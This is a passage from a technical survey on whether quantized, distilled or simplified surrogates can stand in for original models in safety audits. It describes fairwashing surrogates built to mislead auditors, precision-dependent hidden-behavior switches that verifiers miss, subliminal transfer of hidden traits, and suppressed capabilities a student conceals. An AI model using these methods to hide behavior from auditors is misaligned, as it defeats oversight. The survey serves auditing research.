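|P_M(A) − P_S(A)| ≤ √(KL/2)

For the earlier teacher and student that differed by 0.17 nats on "yes" and "no", the inequality allows a gap of up to 0.29, and the actual gap is 0.26. The inequality also holds when the divergence and the gap are averaged over inputs. It allows an average gap of up to 33 percentage points for the ImageNet student with a single teacher, which has a divergence of 0.217 nats, and up to 16 points for the closest IMDB student, which has a divergence of 0.052 nats. For the inequality to limit the gap to 0.1 points, the divergence would have to be no more than 0.000002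 nats.

For rare failures, a sharper calculation is available. If the original fails with probability p and the surrogate with probability q, then

p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ KL

where the KL divergence puts the original's distribution first, as in the distillation experiments. With q at 0.1% and a divergence of 0.052 nats, p can be at most about 2.4%. That is far below Pinsker's 16 points but still 24 times the surrogate's rate. Over a long answer, the divergences at each token add up, so 500 tokens at an average of 0.0001 nats each come to 0.05 nats, almost the same total.

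### Surrogates chosen to mislead

These bounds hold for any surrogate, including one that a company selects because it looks good. But they allow the surrogate to differ from the original, and a company can exploit that difference. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) imagine a company that fears an audit of its unfair model. The company keeps using the model but shows the auditor a fairer, readable surrogate. They call this fairwashing, which they define as promoting a false perception that a model respects ethical values.

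They measure fidelity by agreement, and unfairness by the gap between two groups' rates of positive predictions:

unfairness = |P(ŷ = 1 | s = 1) − P(ŷ = 1 | s = 0)|

Here ŷ is the prediction and s marks the group. Their program, LaundryML, searches for rule lists, which are short sequences of if-then rules, that give a low value of

(1 − β) · misclassification + β · unfairness + λK

Misclassification is the rate at which the surrogate disagrees with the original model, K is the number of rules, and β sets how much fidelity the search gives up to make the surrogate look fair. LaundryML produces many candidate surrogates, and the company can pick whichever suits it.

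In a follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) measured how much fidelity such a surrogate must lose. They trained neural networks and three other kinds of model on four datasets, then fitted logistic regressions as surrogates under a limit on unfairness. For every model and fairness measure, they found a surrogate with high fidelity and less than half the original's unfairness. The table gives the gaps for the neural networks.

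| Dataset and prediction | Groups | Network's gap | Surrogate's gap | Surrogate's fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income: earns over $50,000 | Women, men | 16 points | Under 8 | Over 92% |
| Marketing: opens a term deposit | Aged 30–60, others | 9 points | Under 4.5 | Over 96% |
| COMPAS: reoffends within two years | African-American, Caucasian | 28 points | Under 14 | Over 81% |
| Default Credit: defaults on payments | Women, men | 3 points | Under 1.5 | Over 90% |

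A surrogate can agree with a network on most decisions without reproducing its gap between groups. Suppose two groups are equal in size and the network favors one by 16 percentage points. If the surrogate changes 8% of the decisions in each group, all from yes to no in the favored group and all from no to yes in the other, the gap disappears, but the surrogate still agrees with the network on 92% of people. A developer could do the same with other properties, for example by choosing, from many student models with similar agreement rates, the one that produced the fewest unsafe answers.

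Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues concluded that changes in fidelity alone are not a viable way to detect a fairwashed surrogate. They tested fairwashed surrogates on people the surrogates were not built to explain, and against other models, such as a later version of the original. Fidelity stayed at a similar level in both cases.

One suggestion is to examine all the surrogates that reach a given fidelity and compute the lowest and highest unfairness among them. If the range is wide, the fairness of the surrogate presented is weak evidence about the original. The range measures the opportunity for fairwashing but does not show that a company did it. Comparing disagreements by group may give more direct evidence. In the 16-point example, all the disagreements go against the favored group and in favor of the other, a pattern that a surrogate fitted only for fidelity would be unlikely to produce.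 However, this comparison requires the original's decisions and each person's group, and anyone with those data can calculate the original's unfairness without a surrogate.

### Proofs and number formats

An attacker can choose an input that no test included, so some safety claims have to cover every input in a region. Formal verification tries to prove such claims. A typical claim is that a network gives the same class to every image within a small distance of a given image. Some verifiers encode the network and the negation of the claim as constraints, then use a solver to search for an input that satisfies them all. If no such input exists, the claim is proved. Otherwise, the solver returns a counterexample. Other verifiers calculate the range of values each layer can produce.

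Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, give a network small enough to check by hand:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + 4x₂)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The safety requirement is that the output never falls below 2.7. For all inputs with x₁ between 0.74 and 0.76 and x₂ between 0.49 and 0.51, the first term lies between 0 and 0.05 and the second between 2.70 and 2.80. Their sum is at least 2.70, so the requirement holds for every input in this region.

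The input (0.749, 0.498) lies inside the region and gives 2.745. When Sena and colleagues quantize the network, with 4 bits for the integer part of each number and 6 for the fraction, they report an output of 2.6867 for the same input, which violates the requirement. Dropping the extra binary digits would explain the violation. The inputs would become about 0.734 and 0.484, which are outside the proved region, and the output would be 2.6875, close to the reported figure. If the network instead rounds to the nearest available value, the inputs become 0.75 and 0.5, and the output of 2.75 is safe. A proof therefore has to cover the rounding rule as well as the number of bits.

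Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, state as a general principle that what a verifier has to prove depends on the network's arithmetic (such as real numbers, 32-bit floating point or 8-bit integers) as well as its weights. A property that holds under one arithmetic may fail under another. Quantization can also make a fragile network robust, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *QVIP*, so neither a proof of robustness nor a counterexample automatically transfers between the original network and its quantized version.

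Even full-precision networks are affected, because computers round floating-point numbers. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked small image networks that a verifier had certified as robust around particular images. They dimmed each image until the verifier could only just certify the network around it, then found the nearby image that came closest to changing the class. They changed that image's pixels at random, by at most 0.0000002 at a time, to try to make the running network misclassify it. They tested 32 images from each of two datasets on five standard implementations of the same arithmetic, and in 82 of 320 cases they produced a misclassification that the verifier had ruled out.

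Jia and Rinard had to search for inputs at the very edge of the verifier's guarantee, so their success rate does not show how often ordinary inputs violate it. An attacker who also controls the weights can build a network that behaves differently depending on where it runs, as Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed in *No Soundness in the Real World*. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0, because the format has too few digits to hold 2²⁴ + 1, while double precision gives the correct answer of 1. Including such a sum in a network can create a switch for hidden behavior. Changing the order of additions can have the same effect. Every verifier that Szász and colleagues tested missed these networks, including those that correctly bound the real-valued calculation.

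The direct solution is to verify the network in the arithmetic that users will run. Developers can specify integer arithmetic exactly and get the same result on every machine, but it makes verification harder. Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard, while verifying idealized ReLU networks is NP-complete, which researchers believe is easier. A real-valued ReLU network is piecewise linear, which efficient solvers handle well, but rounding breaks the linear pieces into a huge number of flat steps.

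Zhang and colleagues verified quantized networks with 858 to 894 neurons, at 4 to 10 bits per parameter. Huang, Wu and colleagues (*Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, 2023) verified networks more than twice as large as earlier tools could handle, using the quantization scheme of PyTorch, a common programming framework. Language models have billions of parameters, so this approach is far from verifying the copies that people download.

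### Proving that two networks agree

Equivalence verification addresses the preservation premise directly. Instead of proving a safety claim about the copy, it proves that the copy and the original agree throughout a region, so that any suitable claim proved for one holds for the other there. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, work with three definitions of agreement:

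- ε-equivalence: the two networks' outputs differ by less than ε on every input in the region.
- Top-1 equivalence: the two networks choose the same class on every input in the region.
- δ-top-1 equivalence: they choose the same class wherever the reference network's confidence in its choice is at least δ.

Each definition of equivalence supports different claims. If a network's output is always at least 2.745 and a copy is ε-equivalent with ε = 0.04, the copy's output is at least 2.705, which meets a required minimum of 2.7. With ε = 0.06, the guarantee drops to 2.685 and the claim no longer transfers. ε-equivalence does not imply top-1 equivalence. A network that scores two classes 0.50 and 0.49 and a copy that scores them 0.49 and 0.50 differ by only 0.01 in each score but have different top classes.

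Many of these tools rely on differential verification, which follows the difference between the networks through each layer. If a layer has weights W in one network and W′ in the other, with inputs x and x′, then

Wx − W′x′ = W(x − x′) + (W − W′)x′

Both terms are small when the weights are close and the networks have not yet diverged. Bounding this difference directly gives a much tighter result than bounding each network's output separately and subtracting. But deciding exact ε-equivalence or top-1 equivalence for ReLU networks is coNP-complete, so in the worst case it is as hard as ordinary verification.

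Teuber and colleagues note that top-1 equivalence over a large region is usually impossible to prove for pruned networks, because removing weights or neurons nearly always changes some decisions. Their δ-top-1 definition requires agreement only on inputs where the reference network's confidence is at least δ. At 90% confidence, the reference network's top logit exceeds every other by at least log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, so a small difference between the networks is less likely to change the decision. On networks that classify particle jets, their tool proved this kind of equivalence in 77 cases, compared with 18 for a leading general-purpose verifier. An auditor cannot infer from such a proof that the networks agree on borderline inputs, where a refusal may be easiest to lose.

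Developers can also build equivalence into quantization. *CEG4N* (Matos, Bessa and colleagues, 2022) looks for the fewest bits per layer that preserve a network's decisions on a list of known inputs. A verifier then searches the surrounding region for an input that the quantized copy and the original classify differently. If it finds one, that input is added to the list and the process repeats. If it finds none, the original's robustness in that region carries over to the copy. The largest networks in the experiments had 300 neurons.

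*SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) extends these methods with a weaker guarantee, certifying that two networks' outputs differ by at most ε on at least a share γ of a region, instead of on all of it. Li, Song and Li argue that the strict standard rejects a copy that deviates on 0.5% of inputs just as it rejects one that deviates on 10%. Their method uses Bernstein's inequality, which gives tighter bounds when the difference between the networks varies little. On image networks with five layers of 2,048 neurons, pruned by 1% to 15%, and with γ at 99.99%, they could certify regions with a radius 9% to 20% larger than a worst-case method could. This gives an auditor a proven agreement rate, but the rate is a share of the region's volume, not of the inputs users send, and an attacker can look for inputs in the remaining 0.01%.

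*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes a chain of two proofs for transformers, the design behind current language models. The first shows that a solver-friendly surrogate gives the same output as a circuit on every input in a finite set. The second shows that a readable program matches the surrogate on the same set. The program therefore matches the circuit on every input in the set. This result has no sampling error, but it does not cover inputs outside the set.

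Equivalence checking can cover whole language models when the weights stay the same and only the software changes. Zhan, Xia and Hu (2026), in *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models*, compare versions of a model in two widely used packages, Transformers and vLLM. Their tool runs both versions, looks for matching intermediate results, and works out rules that explain why parts of the two programs are interchangeable. In their tests, it established equivalence for correct pairs of programs and found 10 of 13 known bugs, plus 8 new ones that developers confirmed. A solver proves some of the rules, but the tool checks others, including those for specialized attention code, only on random inputs. The tool compares the mathematical functions that the programs implement, so it does not rule out the rounding differences that Jia and Rinard exploited.

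A user of a quantized language model can more realistically hope to confirm where the file came from. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) notes that a digital signature identifies the publisher of a quantized file but does not show that the file is a faithful conversion of the original weights. It proposes that whoever quantizes a model should also sign a record of the inputs and software environment, so that others can repeat the conversion and compare the results. In a pilot, honest conversions of one model produced three different files, and the published file matched none of them. If a compiler setting made the conversion repeatable, a single comparison would be enough for the check. A match would rule out tampering after the conversion, but the user would still need separate evidence that the quantized model behaves as safely as the one the developer audited.

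## Whether distilled students share their teachers' mechanisms and hidden traits

A proof that two networks give the same outputs does not show how each one computes them. An auditor needs to know this to predict what will happen when someone edits, fine-tunes or disables part of the original. Distilled students tend to keep the overall structure of their teacher's mechanism but rearrange its parts. They can also pick up traits that their training data never mention, and they can lack capabilities that the teacher still has in suppressed form.

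### Telling mechanisms apart by swapping internal values

Suppose two small networks each add three digits, x, y and z. One computes x + y, stores the result in an internal node, and then adds z. The other computes and stores y + z, then adds x. They give the same output on all 1,000 possible inputs, so no test of outputs can tell them apart.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, use a similar adding network to explain the interchange intervention, which can. To test the hypothesis that a network adds x and y first, a researcher takes three steps:

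1. Run the network on a source input, such as (4, 5, 7), and record the value in the internal node.
2. Run it on a base input, such as (1, 2, 3), but overwrite the node with the recorded value.
3. Compare the output with the hypothesis, which predicts 4 + 5 from the source plus 3 from the base, or 12.

In the left-first network, the recorded value is 9 and the output is 9 + 3 = 12, as predicted. In the right-first network, the recorded value is 12 and the output is 12 + 1 = 13, so the hypothesis is false for that network.

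A single swap can mislead. With (4, 5, 6) as the source, both networks output 12, one by adding 9 and 3 and the other by adding 11 and 1. If the researcher picked both inputs at random, the right-first network would match the false hypothesis about 6.7% of the time. Researchers therefore make many swaps and report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the prediction. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses this accuracy to measure how closely an algorithm describes a network.

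The exact relation requires a match on every swap. Let C be the algorithm, S one of its variables, N the network and L the place in N that supposedly holds S. For every base input a and source input a′,

C[S ← a′](a) = N[L ← a′](a)

where the brackets mean that S or L takes the value it would have on a′. If this holds for every intermediate variable in the algorithm, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

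Geiger and colleagues applied the method to two networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. A network based on BERT, an early language model, was right 88% of the time, and swaps showed that it partly followed the tree-shaped procedure that had generated the correct labels. A recurrent network with 46% accuracy showed no sign of the procedure.

To compare a student with its teacher, a researcher can run both on one input, replace the activations at matching locations with those from a second input, and check whether their outputs still agree. *Causal Distillation for Language Models* (2021) adds this comparison to training by penalizing the student when its predictions after the replacement differ from the teacher's. Most studies of trained students use weaker comparisons, such as checking whether a component of the student and a component of the teacher have similar activations.

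### Several explanations can pass the same test

An explanation can pass a swap test without being the only one that fits. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could list the possible explanations. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits within it that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit's neurons could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in 536 ways. They also took two different algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network that could hold their variables. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

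Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, so we don't know how many explanations would fit one.

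It is reasonable to rely on an explanation that isn't unique, provided it predicts what the network will do, helps people control it, and agrees with rival explanations about the intervention someone plans to make. This fails when the explanations disagree about the intervention, as with the earlier network in which either of two nodes could produce a harmful output. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that a proxy supports stronger conclusions only if it rules out the internal explanations that would fit the proxy but fail on the real target. *Position* (2026) lists several assumptions behind interventions that researchers often leave unstated, including that inserting an activation does not switch on a normally dormant parallel circuit.

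Swap tests have a further weakness when the value of interest is spread over many neurons. Researchers then use an alignment map to translate the activations into new coordinates, swap some of those coordinates, and translate back. The map is usually linear, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require it to be. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if any map is allowed, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. One of these assumptions is that different inputs produce different activations, so a sufficiently powerful map can recover the input from the activations and compute the algorithm's variable itself, even if the network never did.

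Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this on indirect object identification, a task in which a model must, for example, complete "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Their maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps avoid this result, but only by assuming that networks encode the relevant information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support for this assumption. It reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do. Before trusting a high interchange accuracy, an auditor should check which maps the researchers allowed and whether an untrained network scores as well.

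### What DistilGPT2 kept from GPT-2

In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) compared the circuits of GPT-2 (12 layers, 124 million parameters) with those of its student DistilGPT2 (6 layers, 82 million parameters). The models' main task was to continue a number sequence hidden in filler text, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2". The logit of the correct next number exceeded that of the last number given by 6.1 in GPT-2 and 3.8 in DistilGPT2, so both models strongly favored the correct answer.

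To find each circuit, they ablated MLP blocks and attention heads (the units within an attention block that move information between tokens) one at a time, replacing each one's activations with averages from corrupted prompts. They kept every component whose ablation lowered the score by at least 20%. Each model retained about 80% of its score when all the other components were ablated, and both scores fell below zero when only the kept components were ablated.

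Haskins and Adams matched heads by inspecting which tokens they attended to, and MLP blocks by comparing the main directions in which their activations varied. They found student counterparts for three of the four main kinds of head. The table shows how much of its score each model lost when they ablated one of these heads.

| Function of the head | Loss in GPT-2 | Loss in DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
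| Attends to earlier similar tokens | 28% | No counterpart found |
| Detects the numbers in the sequence | 33% | 88% |
| Carries the numbers to the final token | 42% | 73% |
| Computes the next number | 35% | 78% |

The student had also merged some of the teacher's components. One MLP block in DistilGPT2 resembled two in GPT-2 that help compute the next number, with similarities of 0.63 and 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1. The student had also lost a flaw, since it had no clear counterpart to a GPT-2 block that pushed the teacher toward repeating the last number.

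An auditor who studied only DistilGPT2 would correctly learn that one head in GPT-2 detects numbers and another computes the next one, but she would badly overestimate the effect of disabling them. Disabling the number-detecting head removes 88% of DistilGPT2's score but only 33% of GPT-2's. Haskins and Adams attribute the difference to backup heads in GPT-2 that the smaller student lacks. If the behavior were harmful, studying the student would make it look much easier to switch off in the teacher than it is.

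Ablating a single component also hurt the student more than the teacher in two other pairs. The average loss was 3.1% in GPT-2 and 12.2% in DistilGPT2, 6.3% in BERT and 16.9% in DistilBERT, and 0.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.2% in Minitron, a student with 4 billion parameters. Each student has half as many layers as its teacher, which alone would roughly double each component's share, but the students' losses were 2.6 to 4 times as large. In one exception, ablating the last MLP block lowered BERT's score by 77% but DistilBERT's by only 5%. The two blocks had an activation similarity of 0.93, so components with similar activations can differ greatly in importance.

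Haskins and Adams also propose an alignment score that automates the comparison. It pairs each teacher component with the most similar student component and averages over the set of pairs M:

A = (1/|M|) Σ S · (1 − |I_T − I_S|)

S is the similarity of a pair's activations, and I_T and I_S are how much each component influences the task, relative to the most influential component in its own model. GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 scored 0.95 on the number task and 0.92 on indirect object identification, even though DistilGPT2 cannot do the second task. The student had a near copy of a GPT-2 head that attends to the previous token, but only a weak version of the head that copies the right name. Even GPT-2 and DistilBERT, which are not teacher and student, scored 0.77. One likely reason the scores are high is that most components barely affect a given task in either model, so their influences agree trivially.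 The score is not the percentage of a mechanism that two models share.

Later studies report similar results. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) reports that DistilGPT2 keeps the circuit GPT-2 uses for greater-than comparisons, but in its upper layers, because it has no direct counterparts to the layers that held the circuit in GPT-2. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) studies interactions, the joint effects of several parts of the input on the output. Distilled students shared more of their teachers' strongest interactions than undistilled students did, while most other interactions shrank to almost nothing. Distillation seems to make a student use the input more as its teacher does, but it also removes many of the weaker interactions, which might include those behind a rarely used behavior.

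### Training a student to match a teacher's circuit

If training on outputs does not determine the student's mechanism, a developer can also train the student to match the teacher's mechanism. *Circuit Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2025) did this with Llama 3 models, using an 8-billion-parameter teacher and smaller students. It used two tasks whose circuits earlier researchers had studied. In entity tracking, the model reads which object is in which box and must say what a given box contains. In the theory of mind task, it must say where a character believes an object is after someone else has moved it.

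Wadhwa and colleagues first paired each attention head in the student with the teacher head whose ablation, or removal, left the teacher's accuracy closest to the student's accuracy after ablating the student head. For example, if removing a student head lowered the student's accuracy from 0.72 to 0.70, its partner would be a teacher head whose removal left the teacher at about 0.70. They acknowledge that this is a heuristic, because two heads can have the same effect on accuracy while performing different functions.

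Corresponding heads in models of different sizes do not share coordinates, so the method compares them through centered kernel alignment (CKA). For a batch of inputs, it records how similar each pair of inputs looks in the student head's activations, and does the same for the teacher head. With the two centered tables of similarities written as K and L,

CKA = tr(KL) / √( tr(KK) · tr(LL) )

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A value of 1 means that the tables match up to scale. The training loss adds the mismatch for every pair of heads c to the usual loss on the teacher's answers:

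L = L_task + λ Σ_c (1 − CKA_c)

The table shows accuracy for the 3-billion-parameter student. Training changed only the heads in the student's circuit, except in the row where all parameters changed.

| Training | Entity tracking | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Teacher's answers, all parameters | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Teacher's answers, circuit heads only | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Answers and randomly paired heads | 0.63 | 0.49 |
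| Answers and whole layers | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Answers and matched heads | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Teacher, for comparison | 0.85 | 0.76 |

Matching the right heads helped, while matching random heads did harm. The results for students trained on answers alone are more useful to auditors. In the 1-billion-parameter student, this training raised entity-tracking accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points, but the average CKA between paired heads rose only from 0.37 to 0.41. With the added head-matching loss, it reached 0.71.

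The figure of 0.71 is partly a result of the training objective, because the loss rewards CKA. Two other measurements depend less on that objective. In the teacher, certain heads attend from the final token to the object in the requested box. The paired student heads gave the correct object 37% of their attention before training, 44% after training on answers alone and 56% after circuit distillation. Wadhwa and colleagues also ranked heads by their causal effect on the answer. The correlation between the rankings of student heads and their teacher partners was 0.18 before training, 0.27 after training on answers alone and 0.55 after circuit distillation. So training on answers alone moved the student slightly toward the teacher's mechanism, but most of its gain in accuracy came some other way. Even circuit distillation produced only a partial match.

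An auditor can use the method only if she has access to the teacher's internals, knows which circuit produces the behavior, and has a student that already shows the behavior weakly. The method can't help her find an unknown mechanism.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also acquire a trait from its teacher that isn't visible in the training data. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The experimenters instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any reply that isn't made up entirely of correctly formatted numbers. They fine-tune a student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats, and ask it to name its favorite animal. In some cases, the student names cats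 much more often than it did before fine-tuning. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in several OpenAI models and in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba.

Their theoretical explanation depends on a shared initialization, meaning that the teacher and student start from the same weights. A short calculation shows why this could matter. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and J the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. One training step on the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

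Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The step therefore never points away from the teacher, even if the inputs are unrelated to the trait. If the student starts from different weights, the output difference is no longer JΔ and the guarantee no longer holds.

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer of traits between independently initialized models, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports the same between two model families, OLMo and Qwen. A Qwen student trained on numbers generated by an OLMo teacher that favored dogs named dogs 5.2% of the time, compared with 10.1% before training.

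In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) have since shown that subliminal learning does not require shared initialization. They worked mainly with Pythia-160M, a small language model with variants that differ in their starting weights, the order of their training data, or both. They compared students of biased teachers with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows how often a student gave the target animal a higher probability than any control did, and the median gain in those runs over the matched control.

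| What teacher and student shared | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same base model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

All four results were statistically significant, so transfer occurred even when the models shared neither property, but it was usually much weaker. Transfer in the last group was not always weak, since the largest gain was 61 points. The strongest transfer between different models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

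Shared weights seem to matter less in on-policy distillation. Tang and colleagues found that a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and that students sharing a base model with their teacher had no consistent advantage. Part of the reason is that the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, including animal names that never appear in the text. Filtering the text alone would therefore not have prevented the transfer. When the researchers limited the loss to the teacher's ten most likely tokens and removed animal names from it, transfer dropped sharply, though some remained in students with the same base model as their teacher.

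Whether a student shows its teacher's trait also depends on the training method and the test prompt. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves a model's weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. Transfer was strongest at intermediate sizes of this addition and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights, so they called the effect an artifact. But Tang and colleagues found transfer with full fine-tuning in Pythia-160M, so that explanation does not hold for every model. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the system prompt from its training and in 13% without it, close to the 9% for the model before fine-tuning. An auditor who tests a student without its training prompt could therefore miss an inherited trait.

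A trait that appears in a student may differ from the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 animals, 30 cities and 30 colors and found that students also gained preferences similar to the teacher's, often more strongly than they gained the teacher's actual preference. An unexpected trait in a student is therefore a reason to examine the teacher, but it does not reliably show which trait the teacher has. The absence of unexpected traits is weak evidence that the teacher has no hidden ones, especially when the auditor has trained the student from fresh weights on sampled text. These experiments involve harmless preferences in mostly small models, and it is uncertain how far the results apply to dangerous traits in large ones.

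### Capabilities that a student leaves behind

Developers sometimes use unlearning to remove a dangerous capability from a trained model. Current methods mostly suppress the capability, and a few steps of fine-tuning can restore it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether a student inherits the capability its teacher suppresses.

The first experiment was an idealized case in which Korean stood in for dangerous knowledge. A reference model with 100 million parameters was trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. An "oracle" of the same design was trained on the English alone, so it had no Korean to suppress. Two students were then trained to match the oracle's outputs on both languages, one starting from the reference model's weights and the other from random weights. Both came to match the oracle almost exactly, with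 a KL divergence approaching zero.

Next, they fine-tuned the oracle and both students on Korean for 500 steps, using several learning rates and recording the fastest relearning at each point. The student that started from the reference model quickly recovered its Korean, while the student with a random start learned it about as slowly as the oracle, which had never known any. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern when they kept addition and subtraction and treated multiplication and division as the unwanted skills.

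The two students had nearly identical outputs but differed in what a little fine-tuning could bring out. Agreement rates and KL divergence could not have revealed this difference, because they only compare the models' outputs before anyone changes the weights. The result is consistent with subliminal learning, because a teacher's active preference slightly changes its outputs, even when it writes numbers, and a student can learn from those changes, whereas a well-suppressed capability leaves little trace in the outputs.

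In practice no oracle exists, so Lee and colleagues applied three standard unlearning methods to the reference models and distilled each result into a randomly initialized student. The students resisted relearning much better than the unlearned models, in some cases almost as well as a model trained without the unwanted data. Students were less resistant when unlearning had worked poorly. In arithmetic, this happened with a method that left the teacher with 62% accuracy on the wanted skills and 6.8% on the unwanted ones, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the best method.

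The student's starting weights can also lie between a full copy and a fresh start. In a method they call UNDO, Lee and colleagues damage a copy of the unlearned model and then repair it by distillation:

θ_start = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβN

N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the old weights to erase. As α rose, the students became more resistant to relearning but took longer to train. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% as much computation. The method also slowed relearning in Gemma-2-2B, a larger model, on a test of knowledge related to biological and cyber weapons, but it lowered general knowledge scores by about 4.9% on average. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled that model on too little data.

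This loss benefits a developer who releases the student, because people will use the student, but it hides the danger from an auditor who uses the student as a surrogate for the original model. Suppose a company suppresses its model's knowledge of pathogens, and an auditor distills the model into a fresh student. The student gives her no useful answers about pathogens, even after she fine-tunes it on a small set of relevant papers. Her finding is correct for the student, but the same fine-tuning might restore the knowledge in the company's model within a few steps. If outsiders can obtain or fine-tune the company's model, she needs to run the fine-tuning test on that model, which requires more than access to its outputs.

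## Simplified and discretized models built to be read

A distilled student arranges its internals in its own way, which limits what an auditor can learn about the teacher by reading the student. A builder can instead simplify the original component by component until a person can follow it, so that each part of the surrogate has a known counterpart in the original. Such surrogates can match the original almost perfectly on familiar inputs, but they usually match it less well on unfamiliar ones. In a recent conversion of whole language models into logic, the match was also much worse on inputs that the original models got wrong.

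Researchers also train networks to be simple or discrete from the start. Such a network has no original, so findings about it don't transfer to any particular model. The findings show what networks tend to learn under the constraint. If people use the constrained network itself, the auditor has read the model in use, so no transfer is needed. Other methods retrain an existing network under the constraint, which produces a related but different network.

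### Simplified attention on unfamiliar inputs

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether simplified transformers still match the originals on new kinds of input. They trained two-layer models on strings of balanced brackets, with 20 bracket types nested up to 10 deep. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent unclosed bracket. After "([]", for example, the next closing bracket must be ")". The first layer of the trained models seemed to compute the nesting depth at each position, and the second seemed to use that depth to find the matching bracket.

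The researchers simplified the attention head in the second layer. For every token, a head computes two vectors, a query and a key. The dot product of one token's query with another's key gives a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that determine how much information the head takes from each token. They tried three simplifications:

- **Fewer dimensions.** Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the directions along which the keys and queries vary most. The researchers kept the first few and dropped the rest of the 32.
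- **Clustering.** An algorithm sorts the keys and queries into groups, and the center of each group replaces its members. This makes them discrete.
- **One-hot attention.** The head gives all its weight to the highest-scoring token instead of spreading it.

The first two depend on data, in this case 1,000 training strings. One-hot attention does not.

On new strings whose patterns of opening and closing had appeared in training, a four-dimensional version matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions. On unseen patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the four-dimensional version often made different predictions. At unseen depths, the original's accuracy dropped to about 75%, and an eight-dimensional version failed at depths 11 and 12 in some cases that the original got right. An auditor who studied these versions would underestimate what the original can do. The version with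 one-hot attention matched the original closely except at unseen depths, where it was slightly more accurate, so an auditor who studied it would slightly overestimate the original there.

A simplified model can do worse or better than the original, depending on what the simplification discards. The directions that vary most capture coarse facts, such as whether a depth is odd or even. This helps locate the matching bracket, because the number of symbols between matching brackets is always even, and it may be enough on easy strings. SVD drops the weaker directions that carry finer distinctions between depths, so the simplified heads tend to pick a bracket that is an even number of positions away from the right one. At great depths, however, the original model errs partly because its attention is too diffuse. A head may give the right bracket the highest weight but still take too much information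 from others. One-hot attention removes this problem by keeping only the position with the highest weight.

A simplification can therefore remove an ability or a defect, and an auditor can't assume that the surrogate gives a conservative estimate of either. Friedman and colleagues suggest that fitting the simplification on more varied data might help in some cases. But SVD keeps the directions that vary most, so it could still drop a feature that varies little but is important.

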